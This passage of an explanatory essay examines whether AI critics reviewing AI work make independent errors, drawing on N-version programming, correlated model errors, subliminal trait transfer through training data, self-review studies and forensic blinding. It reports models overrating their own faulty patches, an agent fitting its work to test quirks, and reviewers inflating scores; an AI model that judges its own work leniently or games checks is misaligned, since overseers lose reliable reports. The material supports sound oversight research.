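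In a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email so that no one would get extra hints. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

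They then ran all 27 programs on one million further inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate the probability that two or more would fail on the same input:

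P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs had failed independently, about 127 of the million inputs should have caused more than one program to fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

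Similar training at one university does not explain the shared faults well, since every one found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. The students had named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

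Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students argued that the experiment was not a fair test. They said that the students in the experiment had programmed too casually, that the acceptance test was too small, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. In one of their own experiments, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

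In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that a shortage of identical faults does not establish independent failures, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than the programs with published failure rates from their critics' experiments. Their reply is one side's account of the dispute, but it cites strong support. A NASA group that included one of the critics later collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, written by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

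In the original experiment, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that program versions fail independently, but only for one small application. Some readers drew a broader conclusion, though Knight and Leveson did not claim that extra versions were useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three of the students' programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee that any particular group will be reliable.

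In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the same specification and agents from five vendors to produce 23 programs in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code gives these numbers of inputs, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
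|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' larger ratios do not show that their programs were more alike than the students'. When programs rarely fail, very few joint failures would be expected if the failures were independent, so even one shared fault can produce a large ratio. The three totals for the agents are almost equal, which would be expected if programs in all three languages failed on largely the same inputs, but does not prove it. As with the students, combining the agents' programs improved reliability on average.

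### Different models with the same wrong answers

Repeated answers from one language model fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory closely. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a correlation of about 0.9 between two answers' errors. Once the average error for each question and batch of runs was subtracted, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. The answers were wrong together because the model tended to get particular questions wrong in a particular direction, and no answer had to influence another. Some batches used different versions of the prompt, and when the researchers did not adjust for this, the remaining correlation reached 0.65 for one model because shared instructions had shifted its errors in the same direction.

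Using different models reduced the correlation to 0.591. N answers with correlation r are equivalent to roughly N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) independent answers. Thirty answers from different models were therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers, and thirty from one model to about 1.1. These were small models making rough numerical estimates, so the figures may differ for other tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mainly by measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, which covered 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

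This measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while the one in Eckhardt and Lee's theory shows how often they are wrong on the same questions. Both measures matter if the hospital's critics must choose one of four explanations for a fault, because two critics who choose different wrong explanations at least reveal a problem by disagreeing.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. They report that *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and includes the probabilities models give to each answer. A hospital that replaces a weak critic with a better one may therefore catch more flaws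 but gain less independence than it expects.

Using a critic from another company may not help much either. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Most pairs of models were much less alike. In Song's comparison of AI reviewers, findings overlapped by 52.2% between reviews by the same model and by 37–46% between reviews by different models.

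Shared errors also affect models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the other models' work. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

Newer measurements suggest that the problem persists among stronger models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The best model is a demanding benchmark, because a user would have to know in advance which model that was, and the vote counted weaker models' answers equally. Even so, the vote was wrong on many questions that at least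 one model answered correctly.

Predictions based on average correlations can understate how often every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs, 0.464, had predicted that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of questions. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each provider. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee had doubted that a single correlation could describe how likely programs were to fail together on different inputs.

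Some measured correlations between judges' errors arise without a shared weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Even excellent forecasters would share some errors, because an unlikely event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

A faulty answer key can also make models seem to share mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare, however. In the study of numerical estimates, removing suspect questions changed the average error that models shared on each question by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key could not explain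 most of the correlation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Two AI roles can also come to share a trait because one model generated training data for another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a surprising form of this, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats.
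2. The teacher produces data that has nothing to do with the trait, such as continuations of a list of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune another model, the student, on this data.
4. They ask the student questions that could reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes acquired the teacher's trait, although the numbers contained no references to cats. The effect depended on the two models sharing an origin, such as the same base model. A plausible explanation is that the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and a student that starts with nearly the same parameters may make similar internal changes when it learns to imitate them. A model with a different origin would have to change in other ways to produce the same output.

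Filtering the data for references to cats cannot prevent this, because it contains none. In the earlier case, a critic might learn the name of a failing company from prices and dates, which were meaningful clues that a careful person could have pieced together, but someone who read the teacher's numbers would learn nothing about cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers later reported it in a small Gemma model. But the effect may depend on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small set of additional ones. OpenAI does not disclose enough about its fine-tuning service for outsiders to tell whether the GPT results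 fit this explanation.

These experiments concern training, so the hospital's critic might come to share the planner's habits if the hospital fine-tuned it on data from the planner, or fine-tuned both on data from a third model. The experiments give no reason to think the critic would pick up those habits merely by reading the planner's ten steps. Separate contexts would not undo what the critic had learned in training, and an inspector who read all the training data might find nothing suspicious.

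### Clean-room software

Some software companies isolate their programmers to show that they have not copied a competitor's program. In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that specification, often after a lawyer has checked that the specification contains none of the original code. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to write a compatible version of the startup software in IBM's personal computers.

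This works because copyright protects how a program is written but generally not what it does. If the second team had no access to the original code, any similarities must come from the specification, common programming habits or the demands of the task. The company keeps records of who saw what and excludes programmers who have worked with the original.

Two such teams are independent in that neither copied the other, but their errors may be correlated. The second team could make the same mistake with cosines that four of Knight and Leveson's students made, or reproduce a mistake in the specification. A company accused of copying does not need premise 4 to defend itself, because a shared bug with an innocent explanation does not show copying.

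Suppose the hospital asks a language model to rewrite its old appointment program and gives the model only a specification. If the original code was public, the model may have trained on it, much like a programmer who read it years ago, and may reproduce parts of it even though the code isn't in its context. Access records for the rewriting session would not show this earlier exposure, and the hospital usually has no complete list of the model's training data.

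Comparing the two programs can help, but it cannot replace the missing evidence. Long identical passages with unusual names or comments would strongly suggest copying. However, the model may have relied on the original's structure even if the code looks different. A few similar lines may also be the only sensible way to perform the task. There would be much better evidence of a clean start if the model's developer could show that its training data did not include the original.

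Training the model on the original program also makes its rewrite less useful as a check. The hospital might run both programs on a year of old bookings and treat matching results as evidence that both are correct. If the original mishandled appointments on 29 February and the model had learned that code, both programs could produce the same wrong date.

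## Experiments on AI reviewers with separate contexts

A reviewer that shares the producer's training but has not seen its reasoning might still catch errors that the producer would defend or overlook. Researchers have begun to test this directly.

### Three ways to change a reviewer

People who recommend an "independent" AI reviewer may have any of three changes in mind.

| Change | What the hospital would do | What the planner and critic could still share |
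|---|---|---|
| New context | Give the ten steps and the requirements to a fresh run of the planner's model | All of their training |
| New model | Give the same material to another company's model | Mistakes in the material, and whatever their training has in common |
| New evidence | Let the critic count the records in the old database | Their training, if they are the same model |

Designers often make two or three of these changes at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped. To measure the effect of a new context, an experimenter has to keep the work and the reviewing model the same, and give the reviewer the producer's conversation in some runs and only the finished work in others. To measure the effect of a new model, she has to keep the material the same and change the model. A full design would test every combination of context and model, with four groups of runs.

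To test premise 4, she also has to record which errors each reviewer misses, not just how many.

### The same error in another speaker's turn

A conversation with a language model consists of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors into one or the other and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The "self-correction blind spot" measures the difference:

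blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 28% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error when prompted to reconsider.

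Tsui attributes the problem to training. Most fine-tuning data for ordinary models contains almost no examples of a speaker correcting himself, while the data for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, contains many. All 14 models tested were ordinary ones, so the blind spot may be smaller in current reasoning models.

The main tests used planted errors, some as simple as answering 1 + 1 with 3. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors to them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. A model can usually avoid planted errors of this kind, but its own errors tend to come from questions that are hard for it. The lower figures are more relevant to the hospital because they suggest that a fresh critic using the planner's model would catch only a small share of the planner's real mistakes.

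In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate their own work. In one test, models wrote patches (program changes intended to fix a fault) and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the program's tests to see which patches worked. They summarised the ratings using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one.

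| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new context, with the patch in the user's turn | 0.99 |
| In the same conversation, one turn later | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the patch | 0.89 |

The models mainly overrated bad patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Giving them more room to reason did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself, so the bias did not come simply from knowing who the author was. In the story experiment described earlier, by contrast, a label reading "your own selection" raised scores, perhaps because it is easier to be generous about a story than about whether a program works.

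The bias was much weaker when the researchers inserted another author's patch into a model's turn and had the model rate it. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will judge its own work.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, report a similar problem from building an AI agent called buddyMe. When the executor and the evaluator shared one client, and therefore one conversation, the evaluator's scores averaged 0.12 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence because they mention it as a lesson from development without explaining how they measured it.

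### Precision, recall and F1

A critic of a long plan has to find specific errors as well as rate the whole. Suppose the hospital plants five errors in its plan, and the critic reports four problems, two of which are planted errors.

- Precision is the share of reported problems that are planted errors: 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.
- Recall is the share of planted errors that the critic reports: 2 ÷ 5 = 40%.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 44%.

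A critic that reported twenty problems and caught four of the five errors would have a recall of 80%, but a precision of only 20% and an F1 of 32%. A critic that finds errors by objecting to nearly everything therefore gets a low F1.

### One model in four review conditions

Song used these measures to test fresh-session review in *Cross-Context Review*. Both this preprint and the later *When Does a Second Model Help?* are single-author papers that have not been peer-reviewed.

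Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 works in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in all. One function for counting business days, for example, treated Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed the works in four conditions, with three runs of each:

1. In a fresh session, it saw only the finished work.
2. In another new session, it saw the work and the user's original request.
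3. In the session that had produced the work, it saw the whole conversation.
4. In that same session, it reviewed the work a second time.

Average F1 was 28.6% for the fresh session, 27.1% for a single same-session review, 23.8% for the new session with the request and 21.7% for a second same-session review. Only the difference between the fresh session and the second same-session review was statistically significant. The fresh session had higher precision than the single same-session review (31.5% against 26.2%) but slightly lower recall (27.1% against 28.3%).

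The first version of the preprint made the stronger claim that fresh-session review beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in all three runs. Song later audited the records and withdrew the claim. Fresh-session review had come first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. The original significance tests had used only the first run.

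The audit also found that, in one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the program that had written the results files. Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output and excluded the run. With it included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives. The records of the other runs contain no raw output either, so nobody can fully check them.

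Even the surviving result does not isolate the effect of context. Under the prompt specified for the second same-session review, the model was to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. A user who asks for two reviews also has both lists of errors, and in the first run the two same-session reviews together found 53 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh-session reviews.

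Language also complicates the comparison. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones mostly in English. Using English may have helped the model reason, but the program that scored the findings looked for Korean keywords, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

The source of the errors may explain why Khullar and colleagues found a clear benefit from a new context and Song did not. Khullar and colleagues had models judge mistakes they had just made. According to Song's logs, separate sessions planted the errors after the work was finished, so the session that produced the work had never argued for them. A fresh reviewer may therefore have little advantage in judging planted errors.

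### Adding reviewers from other companies

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song had three other models review the same 30 works: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed the works with and without the original request. Including the earlier conditions, there were 900 sessions. The table gives the average F1 after the exclusions.

| Reviewer | Work only | Work and request | Session that produced the work |
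|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6% | 23.8% | 27.1%, then 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% | Not tested |

None of the other models differed significantly from a fresh session of the model that had produced the work. This does not show that they were equally good, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. It also left some combinations of model and context untested, so the data don't show whether a different model would benefit as much from a new context, or whether it could read the producer's conversation without harm.

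Song also measured how much the errors found by two reviews overlapped, dividing the number of errors both found by the number either found. Using the same model, the overlap was 52.2% for two fresh-session reviews, 61.8% for two same-session reviews, and 59.9% for one of each. If a new context led the model to notice different errors, the overlap for the mixed pair should have been lower than the other two. Changing the model did reduce the overlap. These results are descriptive, without a significance test, but they suggest that a new context alone did little to change which errors the reviewer missed.

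### Two reviews for the same number of calls

Different models found partly different errors, so a hospital that runs two reviews might do better to use two models. Song compared pairs of reviews from the first run, all done without the original request. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). The difference was significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points.

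However, GPT-5.4 alone also found more errors than Claude alone, 64 against 56, so the mixed pair may have done better because it included a stronger reviewer. A fairer comparison is with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 works for which all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3).

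The mixed pair's misses were not independent either. If they had been, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Some errors were probably hard for both models, as the theory in the previous section predicts. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 87.

The headline figures also came from a favourable run. With other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of fresh Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song then repeated the comparison on 900 published model responses from another project, where mixed pairs found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The reviewing models in that project dated from early 2024 and judged whole responses instead of listing errors, so Song treats the result as neither confirming nor contradicting the main finding.

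The better reviewer may depend on the type of work. On tutorials, all six conditions with another company's model scored higher than all four with Claude. On code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1. Song did not test these differences. The suggested explanation, that a model understands its own way of programming, is a guess.

Other models also introduced their own mistakes. A keyword search classified 9.4% of their false alarms as coming from the reviewer's own training, and most of these were claims that some feature or tool did not exist. A hospital could expect similar objections from an AI critic trained before the hospital's software was released.

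Several problems affect all the comparisons. One model produced all the works, and only one model represented each level of reviewer ability, so the effect of a reviewer's ability cannot be separated from the effect of its being a different model from the producer. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working directory, which may have included the answer files. Song has no record of which directory that was, but none of the model's findings mentioned those files. Nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand. It could credit a review for pointing to the right line without identifying the error, and it counted a real flaw that Song had not planted as a false alarm.

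### Reviewing without the requirements

In the same table, F1 was higher for Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash when reviewers did not receive the user's request, by 4.8, 2.2 and 3.0 points respectively. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.2 points lower.

Song suggests that a reviewer with a list of requirements may just check the work against it, while one without a list has to look for contradictions and gaps in the work. But Claude's difference was not statistically significant, and Song did not test the other models' differences for significance. Fourteen sessions also failed to produce a usable review, eight of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing without the request. If failures count as reviews that found nothing, Gemini's gain falls from 3.0 points to 0.9, and GPT-5.4's small loss becomes a gain of 0.9.

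A critic could find many of the planted errors, such as false facts and contradictions, by reading only the work. But it could not object to a foreign server if it had never seen the requirement to keep the records in the country. Song's result is therefore weak support for hiding requirements, and a designer would need to test whether the critic still catches violations of them before doing so.

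### What happens after an objection

The reviewer that finds the most errors may not improve the answers most. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. The same model, used as the reviewer, detected the largest share of errors but did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement.

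The same-model reviewer rejected too many answers, including 35% of those that were already correct. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the reviewer from the other model family. It did little damage only because the first model usually kept its answers despite the mistaken objections. Of 18 correct answers the reviewer rejected, the first model left 15 unchanged and made the other three wrong. A planner that accepted more of these objections could discard many more good steps. The researchers attribute the better reviewer's advantage to its capability, so this experiment is not clear evidence for using a different model of equal ability.

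### Evaluators that look at the world

A critic with a new context and a new model may still have nothing to go on except what the producer gives it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested an evaluator with its own evidence. An AI agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups, which came from simulated users on a computer it could not reach. After each edit, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep the change:

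- The first accepted whatever the agent claimed was an improvement.
- The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts.
- The third checked whether simulated sign-ups had risen.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that reduced sign-ups | Improvements rejected | Final sign-ups (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 0% | 76.7 |
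| A stronger model | 44% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The count of sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The last row contains only zeros because that evaluator's rule was to accept a change only if sign-ups rose. The second row is more informative, because the stronger model was told to be sceptical and read everything the agent had produced, yet still often judged wrongly. In one case it approved a new banner and list of benefits as a clear improvement, but sign-ups fell by 23. The model could see how long the page had become but could not see how users would react to it.

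Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success it could check in the files, such as including an email field and writing 40 to 80 words. The same model accepted no useless changes, so it could judge carefully, and its earlier mistakes came from a lack of evidence. They also repeated the sign-up task, telling the agent only whether its change had been accepted, not how many people had signed up. The final average was 110.0, so most of the benefit seems to have come from better decisions about what to keep.

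This was a small pilot, with three repetitions of six edits for each evaluator, and the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users behaved. Different rules could make the stronger model's errors more or less frequent. The count was also a narrow measure of success. When the agent removed a step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose, so the change passed. The stronger model had objected to such a change because it would admit unverified users, and a real company might well prefer that judgement.

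New evidence can also be unreliable. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that teaches itself new tasks from public documents. A separate model run uses such documents to write tests of the agent's work, without seeing the official tests. Its verdict matched the official result in 60.7% of 84 cases. About 49% of all attempts passed the official tests, compared with 57% of those that passed the model's tests, so a pass from the model made success only slightly more likely.

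Adding these tests still raised the agent's average score on a set of social reasoning problems from 74.5% to 80.8%. But in the full system, which also looked up outside information for the agent, the score fell from 82.7% with three rounds of revision to 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues suggest that the agent had begun to fit its work to the quirks of the tests.

The hospital could let its critic count the records before and after a trial copy. The critic could discover that a thousand records were missing even if both roles used the same model, and the planner would find the loss hard to explain away. But the counts would still match if every appointment had moved by an hour, so the critic would also need to compare the contents of some records.

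## How much an evaluator should be told

The hospital's critic does better when it can count the records itself, which raises the question of why anyone should withhold information from an evaluator. Premise 5 requires that each role see enough to do its task, and every barrier puts that at risk.

### Why free information should never hurt

There is a mathematical argument against all blinding. Suppose that 20 of every 100 migration plans are flawed, and that the hospital loses ten times as much when a judge approves a flawed plan as when she objects to a sound one. If objecting to a sound plan loses 1 unit, a judge who knows nothing else should object to all 100 plans, for a loss of 80 (80 × 1), rather than approve them all, for a loss of 200 (20 × 10).

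Now suppose she gets a free test report that flags 18 of the 20 flawed plans and 8 of the 80 sound ones. If she objects only to the flagged plans, she misses two flawed plans and raises eight false alarms, so her cost falls to 28. If the report were worthless, she could ignore it and her cost would stay at 80.

In general, let C(a) be the expected cost of action a, and C(a | e) its expected cost once the judge has learned e. Then:

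average over e of [lowest C(a | e)] ≤ lowest C(a)

On the left, the judge picks the action with the lowest expected loss after learning e, while on the right she picks one action in advance. The left side cannot be larger, because she could always take that same action whatever she learned.

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. David Blackwell proved a related result in the early 1950s. If one source of information is only a noisier copy of another, no ideal judge does better with the noisier copy, whatever the consequences of her mistakes.

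The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the judge interprets the evidence correctly, that the evidence takes no money, time or effort to obtain, and that looking at it does not change what she is judging. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Anyone who wants to withhold evidence from a judge therefore has to explain which assumption fails.

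### When it does hurt

An evaluator may give a fact the wrong weight. Suppose somebody tells a fingerprint examiner that the suspect has confessed. A confession is evidence of guilt, but it does not change the ridges on either print, so it should not affect the comparison. Even so, the examiner may start to see similarities that she would otherwise have doubted. Journals that hide authors' names from reviewers do so for much the same reason.

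A fact can also mislead if an interested party chose to report it. Suppose the planner has a faulty copying program that works half the time. It runs ten trial copies and reports one success. Ten trials would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), so the report is almost worthless as evidence that the program is reliable, but a critic who assumes there was only one trial will find it reassuring. An ideal judge would allow for unreported trials, but in practice the right weight depends on how many trials there were, which only the planner knows.

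Finally, using a fact may change how people behave. Suppose nurses report their own near misses to a safety team, and the hospital then shows the reports to the managers who decide on promotions. Even if the managers weigh every report perfectly, nurses who expect them to see the reports will report less, so both the managers and the safety team will know less. Even an ideal manager might therefore do better to promise in advance not to read the reports.

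### The Mayfield fingerprint

Forensic scientists have probably thought harder than anyone else about what an evaluator should see, partly because of one notorious mistake. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint on a bag found in Spain to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, examined the case in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). According to a later report by the same office, Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI, having examined another man's prints, withdrew the identification and apologised.

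The case was unusually hard. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that up to ten points in the print from the bag corresponded to details in Mayfield's print, a degree of similarity it called extraordinarily rare. The similarity confused three FBI examiners and a court-appointed outside examiner.

But the examiners had also reasoned in a circle. They let details of Mayfield's clear print influence what they saw in the print from the bag, and then treated the agreement as evidence. Suppose an examiner finds seven definite points in a smudged print, looks at the suspect's print, and then notices three more points in the smudge. Those three are weak evidence of a match, because the suspect's print led her to look for them.

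The examiners had to see Mayfield's print to compare it with the other one, so withholding it could not have prevented this. They could, however, have seen the prints in a safer order.

### What examiners hear about a case

Other information should play no part in the comparison. In an early experiment by Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, fingerprint examiners saw prints they had judged before, with a new story about the suspect. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements when they believed that he had confessed or had a verified alibi, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, because examiners do not always repeat their own judgements. In another experiment, DNA analysts interpreted the same mixed sample differently if they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea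 bargain.

Cooper and Meterko's review of such research found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that showed confirmation bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, which cites the review, still describes the field as in its infancy. It adds that the strength of the bias depends on how ambiguous the evidence is and how expert the examiner is.

These results led to a distinction between task-relevant and task-irrelevant information. A fingerprint examiner may need to know that a print came from a crumpled plastic bag, because the surface can distort the ridges, but she does not need to know about a suspect's confession. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that some crime laboratories now restrict access to task-irrelevant information.

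For relevant information that can still bias the examiner, such as the suspect's print, Dror and others recommend linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner studies only the trace from the crime scene.
2. She records which features she can see and how certain she is of each.
3. She receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. She keeps the original record, so that anyone can see which features she added or changed afterwards.
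5. If she needs more information, she receives it in stages, starting with whatever is least likely to bias her.

An expanded version of the method orders information by its biasing power, its objectivity and its relevance. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a pathologist should examine the body before reading anything else about the death. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror gives the example of a detective who watches camera recordings before reading what eyewitnesses said. He also quotes a finding that the FBI Laboratory moved towards a linear approach at least partly in response to the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

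The three criteria can conflict, and someone then has to decide which matters more. *Operation makalu air crash* applies them to identifying victims, where a victim's dental records are essential but may also lead an examiner to see what she expects.

### Do examiners need the context?

Critics have long replied that case context makes examiners' decisions more accurate. Good's theorem partly supports them. A confession is evidence about who committed the crime, so an examiner who took it into account might be right more often about who left the print.

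The psychologist William Thompson tested this reply with a probabilistic model of forensic decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarises his main result, which is that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information lowers the threshold of similarity at which examiners declare a match. Small changes in this threshold also had large effects on accuracy. These results come from a model, so the size of the effect in real cases depends on how far context moves the threshold.

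Another objection to telling the examiner about the confession is that the court will usually hear about it too and may count it twice, even if the examiner weighs it perfectly. Suppose the odds of guilt are 1 to 1,000 before either piece of evidence, a confession multiplies them by 10, and a matching print multiplies them by 100. If the two pieces of evidence are unrelated apart from their connection to guilt, the odds become 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of guilt. But if the examiner has already included the confession in her report, the report multiplies the odds by 1,000. A court that attributes all of that to the print and multiplies by 10 again for the confession will reach odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

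Context may therefore improve the examiner's own conclusions, as the critics argue, and still make the court's decision worse. How much an evaluator should be told depends on who makes the final decision and what else they know. A hospital manager who reads the planner's argument and then asks for the critic's verdict is in the same position as the court. If the critic has also read the argument, the manager may count it twice.

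Restricting an examiner's context also means that someone else must read the case file and decide what the examiner needs. That person can leave out something important, as FBI analysts did before September 2001.

### An invented test of the hospital's critic

Suppose the hospital runs three versions of the review, each time giving its critic 100 plans, 20 of them flawed. A missed flaw is again ten times as bad as a false alarm. All the figures in this example are invented.

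| What the critic sees | Flawed plans caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan alone | 12 | 16 | 8 × 10 + 16 = 96 |
| The plan and the requirements | 15 | 6 | 5 × 10 + 6 = 56 |
| The plan, the requirements and the planner's argument | 10 | 2 | 10 × 10 + 2 = 102 |

With the requirements, the critic catches violations that it could not otherwise recognise and stops objecting to unusual steps that the hospital asked for. When it also sees the planner's argument, it raises four fewer false alarms but overlooks five more flaws. An ideal judge would have ignored the argument and kept the cost at 56, so this critic must be giving the argument too much weight.

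Accuracy alone would hide the harm of showing the critic the argument, because it judges 89 plans correctly without the argument and 88 with it. Showing the argument would reduce the total loss only if a missed flaw counted less than 0.8 times as much as a false alarm. Objecting to every plan would give a loss of 80, so the critic is worth using only when it has the requirements and not the argument.

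The hospital could apply sequential unmasking by having the critic record a verdict before it reads the argument. If every objection in the last row also appeared in the row above, the hospital could see from the records that the argument made the critic withdraw nine objections, five of them correct. It could then allow the critic to add objections after reading the argument but not to withdraw any.

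Real critics may behave differently, and some of Song's reviewers scored slightly higher without the user's request.

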